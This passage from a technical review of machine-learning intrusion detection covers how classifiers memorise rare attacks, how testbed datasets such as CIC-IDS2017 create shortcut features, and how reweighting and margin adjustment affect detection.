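The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as a neural network's random starting weights. If a network classifies an attack correctly in 98% of training runs that include it, but in only 30% of runs that leave it out, the score is 0.68. An example that the classifier gets right either way has a score near zero.

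Feldman proves that, on average, the memorisation score equals the gap between the error on new data and the error on training data. The same reasoning applies to each class separately, so when the training error is zero, the average score for a class is its error rate on new data. In the numerical example above, the average score would be 0.34 for the rare class and 0.023 for the common class.

Measuring the score directly would require retraining the classifier many times without each example. For 50,000 examples, this means millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a cheaper method, which uses the same set of models for every example:

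1. Draw a random 70% of the training data and train a model on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with new random subsets.
3. For each example, find the share of models trained with it that classify it correctly, and subtract the share of models trained without it that do so.

The memorisation scores were estimated from 2,000 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600, which is enough to estimate its score with a standard error of at most about 0.05. Each estimate is an average over training sets 70% as large as the original, so it can differ somewhat from the score as defined for the full dataset.

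About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The highly memorised examples looked like a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled or meaningless ones. Removing every example that scored at least 0.3 lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits with many examples of each.

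Both the definition and this method would underestimate memorisation in network data. If a password-guessing campaign produced 1,000 nearly identical flows, removing one would leave 999 near copies, and the classifier would still classify the missing flow correctly. Training on a random 70% of the flows would leave about 700. Every flow would have a memorisation score near zero, even if the classifier could recognise nothing except that campaign. To detect this kind of memorisation, a researcher would have to leave out the whole campaign.

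Feldman and Zhang also tried a much faster way to find memorised examples. They trained a network once on all the data, froze everything but its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. This failed completely to identify the memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. Although they ran the test only on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the result limits what the theory of Lyu and colleagues can explain. That theory takes the features as given, whereas a network trained from scratch can also adapt its features to individual rare examples.

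### Why memorising can improve accuracy

Feldman argues that for some data the most accurate classifier has to memorise, although textbooks usually treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. He assumes that each class has many subtypes, most of them uncommon, and that a classifier can't reliably recognise a subtype without having seen an example of it.

Suppose a training set of n examples contains exactly one example of some subtype. If the subtype makes up about 1/n of all cases, more examples will appear in future data, and learning the label of this one will help classify them. If the subtype is far rarer than that, learning its label is almost useless. No learning method can tell from a single example which of these is true. A classifier that ignores all one-off examples to avoid the useless ones will also lose the useful ones.

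This example applies a distribution from Feldman's paper to attacks. Half of all attacks belong to 50 subtypes that each make up 1% of attacks. The other half belong to 5,000 subtypes that each make up 0.01%. In a sample of 100 attacks, on average, about 18 of the more common subtypes and about 50 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. If a detector recognises every subtype in its training data and no others, it will catch 32% of future attacks. If it ignores the subtypes that appear only once, it will catch 13%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 18 more common subtypes, but the detector has to memorise all 68 one-off examples to be sure of including them.

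Feldman's general result is that ignoring one-off examples adds at least τ₁ to the error rate for each example ignored, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subtype, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The expression α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subtype appears exactly once, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared once. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes that follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that does no better than guessing on the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

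The accuracy a classifier loses by not memorising depends heavily on how common the subtypes are. Feldman proves that this loss almost disappears if every subtype's frequency is either much higher or much lower than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The training data contain many examples of each common subtype, and the rare subtypes will hardly ever appear again.

Feldman and Zhang found direct evidence that memorising single examples can improve accuracy. Using the same 2,000 models, they measured how much each training photograph improved accuracy on each test photograph of the same category. In 1,641 pairs, the classifier had substantially memorised the training photograph (a score of at least 0.25), and including it in training raised the chance of classifying the test photograph correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, only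 about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of those appeared in only one pair. In most pairs, the two photographs looked alike.

Feldman's theory implies that limits on memorisation, such as strong regularisation, harm small groups more than large ones. In one of his calculations, two groups have equally varied subtypes, but one has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 raises the error rate by 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. If attacks are as varied as normal traffic but much rarer, a penalty that suits the normal class may prevent the classifier from learning useful information about attacks.

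### Wrong labels and false alarms

Some one-off examples are errors. In their survey of memorisation research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that researchers often treat together: a class with few examples, an unusual but valid example within a class, and an example with a wrong label or corrupted features. They argue that a classifier should memorise the unusual examples but not the errors, and that general methods for reducing memorisation suppress it for both.

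In Feldman's model, memorising a one-off example is worthwhile as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label. That assumption is reasonable for most photographs but less safe for network traffic, which is hard to label. If an analyst labels a harmless but unusual flow as an attack, a classifier that memorises it will raise an alarm whenever similar traffic appears.

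The survey describes methods that use less computation to find examples a classifier may have memorised. One tracks whether the classifier gets each example right at successive stages of a single training run. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with a measure that requires retraining many models. Analysts can use high scores to choose which examples to check, but a high score doesn't show whether an example is an unusual attack or a labelling error.

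Memorising an attack can cause many false alarms even when its label is correct. Feldman's theory weights all errors equally and assumes that subtypes with different labels don't overlap. Suppose instead that a classifier memorises one attack and then flags everything similar to it, including 1 in 10,000 normal flows. On the network with a million flows and ten attacks a day, this adds 100 false alarms a day. If the subtype makes up 1% of attacks, it appears about once every ten days, so the memorised example produces about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it catches. These false alarms barely lower overall accuracy, but an operator would notice them.

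### Whether the same attacks return

Feldman's argument requires training data and future data to come from the same distribution, so that subtypes in the training data recur at their usual rate. This is plausible for many attacks. If criminals use the same password-guessing program against hundreds of companies, a single recorded campaign may be enough to recognise the others. In such cases, memorising rare attacks makes a classifier useful for the same reason that a signature is useful.

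The classifier must also apply what it memorised to the rest of the subtype. Feldman shows that some methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, do this under suitable conditions. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new record the label of the most similar training record, so one example can be enough if the members of a subtype resemble each other more than they resemble other records. But a classifier that recognises a campaign by an incidental detail, such as the address of the attacking machine, gets the training examples right without learning anything that would help it detect the next campaign.

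The argument fails for an unseen attack family because the training data contain no example of it to memorise. Memorising other families helps only if the new one resembles them. Zaro's model, trained without port scans, missed most of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Attackers can also deliberately break the assumption by changing their methods once defenders start to catch them. The 32% detection rate in the example with 100 attacks would then be too high, even though the calculation is correct.

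### New combinations of memorised parts

An attack that combines familiar parts in a new way falls between a repeated attack and an entirely unfamiliar one. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied whether memorising rare parts helps with combinations that never appeared in training.

Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number. Each record has a few active features from a very large set, and some features are far more common than others. Under suitable conditions, most records contain at most one rare feature. The model can learn the common features' effects from the many records that contain them. In a record with a single rare feature, whatever the common features do not explain must come from the rare one, so one example can be enough to learn its effect. The model then adds up the effects of several rare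 features correctly, even if they never appeared together in training. If the training values contain random noise, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to the number of rare features in the combination.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that had to add up three handwritten digits. They gave ten unfamiliar characters from Omniglot, a collection of the world's alphabets, values from 0 to 9, and put each character into the training data exactly once. Each test case combined two of these characters, which had never appeared together. They trained each network with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation:

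| How the network combines the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Processes each separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

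The networks that processed each image separately did much better when they had memorised the training data. Weight decay raised their training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but multiplied their test loss by 5 to 16. The network that mixed the images from the start did badly either way, even though it too fitted the training data almost perfectly without weight decay. Memorisation therefore helped only when the network's structure matched the task's. Strong weight decay changes more than memorisation, so the comparison doesn't prove that memorisation alone caused the difference.

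By analogy, a detector trained on one attack that used a certain scanning tool and another that used a certain method of stealing data might recognise a third attack that used both. This would work only if the tool and the method left the same traces together as they did separately, and if the detector represented them separately. Adding digits is an unusually favourable task because each digit contributes the same amount whatever the others are. An attack made of unfamiliar parts would still go undetected.

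Zhou and colleagues note that memorisation can do harm when examples have wrong labels or when a rare feature is linked to the label only by chance. The second problem is hard to avoid with few attack examples. If all the examples of a family come from one recorded campaign, every peculiarity of that recording coincides with the attack label, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the peculiarities that belong to the attack from those that do not.

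## Shortcuts: features that identify the recording and not the attack

A shortcut is a feature, such as the address of the attacking machine, that predicts the label in the recorded data but has no lasting connection to the attack. Shortcuts are common in intrusion detection because researchers usually stage the attacks in public datasets, using a few machines and tools over a short period.

### How a testbed creates shortcuts

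Traffic from working networks contains private information, and removing addresses and message contents makes the data less useful. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that most public datasets therefore contain traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory network, or testbed. In CIC-IDS2017, for example, most attacks came from one machine on a fixed timetable, so the attack label coincides with that machine's operating system, the default settings of the attack tools and the hour of the recording.

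The number of campaigns determines how many such coincidences remain. Suppose a dataset has 80 two-valued features unrelated to the attack. All normal flows share one value of each feature, and each campaign independently has an even chance of having the other value in all of its flows. On average, about 40 features separate attacks from normal traffic perfectly with one campaign, 2.5 with five, and 0.08 with ten. Recording more flows from the same campaigns doesn't reduce these numbers. Ten campaigns from the same machine don't help much either, because they share its peculiarities.

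When many features separate the classes equally well, many different classifiers get the same score, and nothing in the data favours one that relies on the attack's real effects. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. In *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)*, Willinger, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual test, which uses records held back from the same dataset, can't resolve it, because all of these classifiers pass.

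### Imitating a trained model with a small tree

One way to look for shortcuts is to find out which features a trained model relies on. This is hard for a neural network or a random forest, because each decision combines a great many numbers or trees. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a program called Trustee, which trains a small decision tree to imitate the model so that an expert can read the tree instead. It works as follows:

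1. Collect the model's answers for all the training records. The tree will learn to reproduce these answers, right or wrong.
2. Draw a random sample of the records, train a decision tree on part of it, and compare the tree with the model on the rest.
3. Add the records on which they disagree to the pool again, with the model's answers, so that later samples contain more of them. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times.
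4. Keep the tree that agrees best with the model, and prune it to the few branches that cover the most records.
5. Repeat the whole procedure about ten times, and choose the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues call the agreement between tree and model fidelity. For classifiers they measure it with the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate D:

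F1 = 2PD / (P + D).

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. To measure fidelity, the model's answers take the place of the true labels.

A tree that needs only two or three features may be a sign that the model relies on a shortcut, but it can also mean that the task is easy. An expert who knows how networks behave has to make that judgement when using Trustee. High fidelity shows only that the tree and the model agree on the data at hand. If two features always change together in those data, a tree that uses one can agree perfectly with a model that uses the other.

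This limit matters in one of their examples, a neural network that distinguishes traffic inside a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each connection, and its developers reported precision and detection rates of at least 99.9%. A decision tree with three tests, each on a single byte, reproduced all of the network's classifications.

The cause was how the recordings had been saved. All the non-VPN samples contained Ethernet headers, which hold the hardware addresses of machines, while about 90% of the VPN samples had none. As a result, the same byte position held different information in the two classes from byte 40 onwards. Byte 49 held a transport protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples.

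Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote the tree's three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN traffic. If the network had followed the same rule as the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. Its scores did not change, so they overwrote longer ranges:

| Bytes altered | Average detection rate over both classes | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
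| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

With the first 128 bytes replaced with random bytes, the network did little better than chance. The tree had identified three of the shortcuts, but the network could also use others. Part of the decline may have occurred because the random bytes made the inputs unlike any real traffic.

### Heartbleed: a perfect score, then no detections

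The same study describes a classifier that failed on a rare attack, Heartbleed, despite a perfect test score. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017 with 78 features per flow, holding back a quarter of the data for testing. That left about eight Heartbleed flows for training and three for testing. They rebalanced the training data by randomly duplicating records of the rare classes. The forest's F1 for Heartbleed on the three test flows was 1.0.

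Trustee's full tree for this forest had 899 nodes. Pruned to its three largest branches, it separated every Heartbleed flow with one rule, that the largest packet from the server exceeds about 12,000 bytes. This is a sensible rule. In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a short message but claims that it is long, and a vulnerable server fills its reply up to the claimed length with whatever is in its memory. (The tree's rules for password guessing look more like shortcuts, because they identify attacks on file transfer and remote login by their standard port numbers, 21 and 22.)

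When Jacobs and colleagues removed the packet-size feature, the total waiting time between packets from the server separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well. This total was very large because the attacker in the recording had kept the connection open between messages, which Heartbleed doesn't require.

They therefore generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool and packet sizes, but closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest classified none of them as Heartbleed, and its F1 fell to 0. The published scores cover only the Heartbleed label, so the forest may still have flagged some of the flows as another kind of attack.

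The result also shows that the small tree is an incomplete explanation of the forest. The new flows kept the large packets on which the tree splits, so its rule should have caught them. The forest must also have relied on other features, most likely waiting time. A random forest typically considers a random subset of features at each split, so different trees probably separated the same eight flows in different ways. Duplicating the flows gave the forest more copies to fit but no example of a Heartbleed attack with a short connection. In the original data, size and timing always indicated the same class, so the small tree could match the forest's predictions almost perfectly without using timing.

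Three successes in three trials proved little, since they are compatible with a true detection rate of 37%. The 1,000 failures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all of them came from one tool with one change to its behaviour. They show that the forest missed a realistic variant of an attack it had seemed to detect perfectly, but not what share of all variants it would miss.

### Packet lifetimes and single bits

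Some detectors use raw packets instead of hand-made features. nPrintML, another model that Jacobs and colleagues examined, represents each bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets as a feature with a value of 0 or 1, or −1 if the bit is absent. This gives 4,480 features per flow. On CIC-IDS2017, nPrintML had an F1 of 0.999.

The top of the extracted tree relied on the time-to-live (TTL) field, which the sending machine sets to a starting value and each router on the way reduces by one. Most of the attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which sets it to 64, while the distributed denial-of-service attack came from Windows 8.1, which sets it to 128. The attacking machines were also outside the recorded network and the normal users inside it, so their packets had crossed different numbers of routers. A few bits of the TTL field were enough to tell the classes apart.

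Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits, retrained the model, removed the next most prominent features, and continued until only the bits for TCP options remained. These are optional settings in the packet header of TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections. Using only those bits, nPrintML still had an F1 of 0.990. In the earlier calculation, a dataset with 4,480 irrelevant features would contain about 140 perfect separators after five campaigns and four after ten. Header bits are far from independent, but the calculation may help explain why removing one shortcut from such a model has so little effect.

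To see how the model would do elsewhere, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic on a university campus and labelled it with the signature system Suricata. The test data contained 1,344 flows from attempted denial-of-service attacks, 1,366 port scans and 1,337 flows that had raised no alert:

| Class | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No alert | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
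| Port scan | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

Even the port scans that the model detected were detected for a dubious reason. Most scans in the training data consisted of one packet, and the model had learned to treat the absence of a second packet as a sign of a scan. On the campus network, most scans had a second packet, which the attacker sends to reset the connection, so the rule failed. Suricata's labels are imperfect, and the campus attacks may have differed from the recorded ones in many other ways, but these problems can hardly explain a fall from near-perfect scores to no denial-of-service detections.

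An artificial recording can also inflate an anomaly detector's results, even though the detector trains only on normal traffic. Kitsune, a set of autoencoders, appeared to detect the Mirai malware, which takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. In the recording, infected devices sent about six times as many packets per second as in normal traffic, and Trustee's tree showed that Kitsune relied mainly on volume. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the malware's scanning packets, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell to the normal range. Arp and colleagues had already found that a simple boxplot did about as well as Kitsune on the original recording.

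Jacobs and colleagues chose models whose code and data were public, and they warn that so few models don't represent the whole field. Their cases show that shortcuts can produce near-perfect scores, but not how often this happens.

### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

The program that turns packets into flow records can also create shortcuts, even when the attacks are realistic. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the raw packets of CIC-IDS2017 and the code of CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the dataset's flow records.

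A TCP connection normally ends after each side has sent a packet with a FIN flag, which signals that it has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN, so the few remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label. Engelen et al. call these fragments appendices and found that they made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset. An appendix contains none of the attack, but its details vary with the attack tool. The random forest that Engelen et al. trained learned to tell the appendices of different attacks apart by features such as header length.

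The labels were also a problem, because the dataset's makers labelled every flow between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the attack as malicious, whatever it contained. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet recording, for example, two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach their controller failed. The forest therefore learned to recognise botnet traffic by its reset packets, so in practice it was detecting failed connections.

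At least one attack did not work: DoS Hulk, the largest attack class in the original data, with 230,124 flows. It was meant to keep a web server's connections open until the server could serve nobody else, but the requests sent in the testbed included an instruction to close each connection.

Engelen and his co-authors rebuilt the flows, moved attack flows without any data from the attacker to a category called "attempted", and trained a random forest on each version. For the test they counted attempted attacks as benign. The classes changed as follows:

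| Attack class | Original flows | Corrected flows | Original F1 | Corrected F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Website password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Database (SQL) injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0 |
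| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after, because the large classes dominate it. Several of the smaller classes improved greatly, but some had only a handful of test flows. On the original data, this forest caught 67% of the Heartbleed test flows and Jacobs and colleagues' forest caught all of them, a difference of one flow in a test of three.

Higher scores on cleaner data are not evidence that the classifier will work elsewhere, because moving failed connections out of the attack classes also made the task easier. In the corrected data, the absence of reset packets became an important sign of botnet traffic, which is unlikely to be a lasting property of botnets. A classifier can also switch from a shortcut to a real sign of the attack with almost no change in its score. For the slow HTTP attack, which sends a request in fragments with long pauses,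 F1 barely changed, but the forest began to rely on the time between packets, a feature a human analyst would also check.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes* (Lanvin and colleagues) also reports out-of-order packets, duplicated packets and attacks that the labels miss. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) reports that the missed attacks include mislabelled port scans and that duplicates made up between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's packets. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in how the makers staged, processed, documented and labelled both this dataset and its 2018 successor, and concludes that these errors cast doubt on the findings of many publications. *Network Intrusion Detection: A Comprehensive Analysis of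 CIC-IDS2017* describes another reconstruction of the dataset, made with a new feature-extraction program, that improved the results of every algorithm tested.

Pekar and Jozsa were more sceptical of the corrections. In two corrected versions they found single flows with more than 100 FIN or reset packets, which standard flow-recording tools would not normally produce. They built two more versions and compared all five. A random forest scored highly on every one, regardless of its flaws. This is compatible with the large changes that Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen saw in individual classes, since an overall score can hide them. Researchers therefore can't use a high score to confirm that a dataset is sound, as some had done with CIC-IDS2017.

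The problems extend beyond one dataset. For *Pillars of Sand* (2022), Engelen, Flood and colleagues examined 67 attack classes in five widely used datasets by hand. They found at least one problem in 57 of them:

| Problem | Classes with most flows affected | Classes with some flows affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repetitive attack traffic | 22 | 5 |
| Side effects of the simulation | 16 | 1 |
| No identifiable attack | 10 | 1 |
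| Wrong labels | 6 | 14 |
| Attack without effect | 5 | 1 |

For almost every class, the attacks barely overlapped with normal traffic in the measured features. A neural network trained to predict whether two flows belonged to the same class needed only about 200 samples to reach 95% accuracy for virtually all classes. Some attacks, such as port scans, are repetitive, so easy separation isn't always a flaw in the data. But an attacker who tries to blend in with normal users would be harder to detect than the attacks in these recordings.

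### Shortcuts that survive a clean split

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, show why scores can remain over-optimistic even with the common remedy of keeping each recording's flows entirely in either the training or the test data. They studied CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3,617,388 flows from a testbed of internet-connected devices, with 126 separate captures plus a large body of purely normal traffic.

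One of the dataset's seven attack categories, ARP spoofing, redirects other machines' traffic through the attacker, so many machines appear as sources. In the other six, a single machine sent 99.5% of the 680,865 attack flows. The recordings of the seven categories also did not overlap in time.

Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of features. The behavioural set contains 55 statistics such as packet sizes, traffic volumes and timing within a flow. Another adds the absolute date and time of the flow, and the broadest has no dates but adds host addresses, ports and application details to the behavioural statistics. They put 80% of the captures in each attack category into the training data and the rest into the test data, and repeated this with three random seeds. Their main measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for normal traffic. The table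 gives its mean and standard deviation over the three runs, in percent:

| Model | Addresses, ports and application details included | Behaviour only | Behaviour and date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LightGBM (trees built in sequence) | 88.4 ± 6.4 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 99.3 ± 0.4 |
| Random forest | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 97.4 ± 1.2 |
| Neural network | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 84.1 ± 13.0 |
| Linear classifier | 89.9 ± 6.4 | 90.6 ± 7.0 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |

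Adding the date raised LightGBM's score from 92.6% to 99.3%, although the date contains no information about how an attack works. A decision tree can isolate a period by requiring the date to be later than one value and earlier than another, then detect attacks within it. A linear classifier has only one weight for each date feature and can't isolate several scattered periods, so adding the date didn't improve its score.

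With only three runs and standard deviations of up to 13 points, most of these averages are imprecise. LightGBM's gain of 6.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its behavioural score. Three very different models had behavioural scores with the same mean and spread, which suggests that the choice of test captures caused most of the variation. The neural network's decline is even less certain because it came from denial-of-service detection, which averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. Two runs near 100% and one near 18% would produce those figures.

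The evidence from ARP spoofing is much firmer. Using only behavioural features, LightGBM detected 35.7% of the spoofing flows, and the other three models detected almost the same share. When the date was added as a feature, LightGBM detected 99.5%. Both LightGBM figures varied by less than half a percentage point between runs.

Keeping training and test captures separate did not expose this shortcut, because each category's test captures came from the same period as its training captures, so the date predicted the label equally well in both sets. A shortcut lowers the test score only if the feature relates to the label differently in the test data. In later traffic from a working network, every flow would fall outside all the recorded attack periods, and a detector that relied on those periods would have no basis for classifying it.

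Roy and Minu also tried the conventional random split of individual flows. This raised LightGBM's attack detection by 14 points with the host addresses removed, by about 13 with them included and by 5 on behaviour alone. They attribute the increase to flows from the same capture appearing in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 did not rise, however, and on behaviour alone it fell by 3.9 points because attack precision dropped from 86.8% to 73.4%. The two methods also produce test sets with different mixtures of attacks, so the 14 points don't measure the effect of shared captures alone. With the date included, the choice of split made almost no difference, and detection exceeded 99% either way.

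The models depended on suspicious features much more for some attacks than for others. Using behaviour alone, without addresses, ports or application details, the tree-based models and the neural network still caught more than 99.8% of denial-of-service, scanning and SQL injection flows. In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through regular messages disguised as ordinary lookups of website addresses. The same three models detected 27.8% of beaconing flows when they had the addresses, ports and application details, and none when they used behaviour alone.

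Roy and Minu believe that the models had memorised the address of the attacking machine. The comparison doesn't isolate the address, however, because it also removed ports and application details. The failure is easy to understand, because the 1,611 beaconing flows were scattered among more than a million normal ones in the same captures, and a single disguised lookup looks like any other. The regular timing becomes visible only across many flows, so a classifier that examines one flow at a time has little to learn from.

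### Removing features

The simplest precaution is to delete features that identify a particular machine or moment. Roy and Minu recommend removing host addresses and absolute times before training, and Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen give similar advice for CIC-IDS2017, whose original files still contain them. They consider the destination port debatable, since it reflects the service under attack as well as the testbed.

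Standard lists can miss the peculiarities of a particular dataset. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, instead rank every packet field by how much it reveals about the label, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. An expert then examines the top of the ranking. They applied the method to 19 datasets for identifying VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications, and distinguish three kinds of suspicious field:

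| Kind of field | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the machine or service | Addresses, ports, server names | Usually remove |
| Has an arbitrary starting value | Packet sequence numbers, TCP timestamps | Replace with differences between packets |
| Depends on the network or system | Packet lifetime, window size, checksums | Compare across networks |

The TCP window size, the amount of data a machine is ready to receive, is an example of the last kind. For the same applications, its distribution changed greatly between a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one, while the distribution of packet length hardly changed.

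Wang, Xie and colleagues then hid each group of fields and retrained two kinds of model. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered a neural network's accuracy from 88% to 83% on a VPN dataset, and from 39% to 29% at telling ten kinds of ransomware apart. Hiding other fields had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers argue against automatically removing every suspicious field, because the same field can be a shortcut in one setting and useful in another. For example, in a factory where machines keep fixed addresses, an address may be a sensible feature for a detector used only on that network.

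The ranking scores each field separately, so it can miss a pair of fields that identify the label only in combination. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a good feature. For example, Heartbleed's oversized replies would rank very high, and deleting that feature would remove the best sign of the attack.

The score after deleting a feature is just as ambiguous. If it falls, the feature may have been a shortcut or a real sign of the attack. If it stays the same, the model may have relied on real signs of the attack all along, or it may have switched to another shortcut, as nPrintML did after each deletion.

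### Generating new attacks

Testing a model on new attacks is more direct than interpreting its internal rules. In the Heartbleed experiment, Jacobs and colleagues kept what makes the attack work and changed a detail that attackers can freely change. The result contradicted the most natural interpretation of the small tree.

The same idea can improve the training data. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen recommend using several tools and configurations for each kind of attack. A testbed could also send normal traffic from the attacking machines, launch attacks from ordinary users' machines, and mix both throughout the day. Address, operating system and time would then no longer predict the label.

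Each new variant has to be a working attack, and given the failure of DoS Hulk, researchers need to check that it is. The results also depend on which variations the researchers think of. If they change only the connection's length, a classifier that depends on the attacker's operating system will still pass the test. As with campaigns, the number of variants matters more than the number of flows.

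## What reweighting, resampling and synthetic attacks can repair

The easiest response to a shortage of attacks is to make more use of those already in the training data. Developers can give attacks more weight, discard normal records, shift the boundary between the classes, or create artificial attacks by interpolating between recorded ones. These methods usually make a classifier flag more records, but they much less often improve how well it ranks attacks above normal traffic.

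### Class weights and duplicates

Training usually minimises a classifier's average loss, where loss measures how badly the output fits a record's label. Class weights multiply the loss on each record by a number that depends on its class. One common choice, which *ST-GAT* (2026) describes in a comparison of remedies for intrusion detection, is a weight inversely proportional to class size. With 50 attacks among 100,000 records, each attack then counts 1,999 times as much as a normal record. Including each attack 1,999 times in the training data, without class weights, gives the losses the same relative weight.

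In a simple model with plenty of data, changing the class ratio mostly moves the offset. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, derive the best possible rule for two Gaussian classes with the same spread. In this rule, the class ratio leaves the feature weights unchanged and only adds a logarithm to the offset. Going from equal classes to 1,999 normal records per attack shifts the offset by log 1,999, or 7.6.

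Even this effect fades as training continues if the classifier is flexible enough to separate the training data. For a correctly classified record with a large score z, the logistic loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(z − log w)), so a weight of 1,999 is equivalent to lowering the record's score by 7.6. As scores grow without limit, 7.6 becomes negligible. Training therefore approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without weights or duplicates, as Mor and Carmon (2025) explain in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*. Stopping early or penalising large feature weights preserves some of the effect.

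Duplicates can make a decision tree more likely to memorise individual attacks. Developers often require every final branch of a tree to contain at least, say, 20 records, so that the tree can't isolate a single attack. With 1,999 copies of each attack in the data, a branch can contain copies of just one attack and still meet that minimum.

### Moving the boundary without turning it

Margin adjustment requires the classifier to keep a larger distance from the rare class than from the common one. Suppose that rare training records must lie at least τ times as far from the boundary as common ones. For separable data and a linear max-margin classifier with margin κ, Lyu and colleagues prove that

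- weights(τ) = weights(1)
- offset(τ) = offset(1) + κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1).

The unadjusted boundary lies midway between the nearest training records of the two classes. Changing τ moves it towards one class or the other without changing its direction. The fraction (τ − 1)/(τ + 1) lies between −1 and 1, so the boundary stays within the gap between the classes.

In the earlier numerical example, with a learned signal of 1.2 and an offset of −0.8, the classifier missed 34% of new rare cases and misclassified 2.3% of common ones. Choosing τ to minimise the average of the two error rates brings the offset to zero, and both errors become Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%. A classifier with the ideal direction would have the full signal of 1.75, and both errors would be Φ(−1.75), or 4.0%. Margin adjustment therefore lowers the average error from 18.4% to 11.5%, which is about half of the possible improvement. No choice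 of τ can achieve the other half, because the classifier learned the wrong direction.

The operator of a detector may not want the first half, because it raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 11.5%. On a network with a million flows a day, that means about 92,000 more false alarms daily. If the operator sets the threshold from normal traffic, the value of τ makes no difference, and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate stays at 53%.

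### Discarding normal records and adjusting logits

Discarding normal records can change the direction as well as the offset, because it changes which records the boundary has to fit. Mor and Carmon analyse this with Gaussian classes in a very large number of dimensions. In their model, if the classifier has no offset, its weights are approximately the sum of all attack records minus the sum of all normal records. The error on new attacks is then about

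Φ(−s·n₁/√(n₁ + n₀)),

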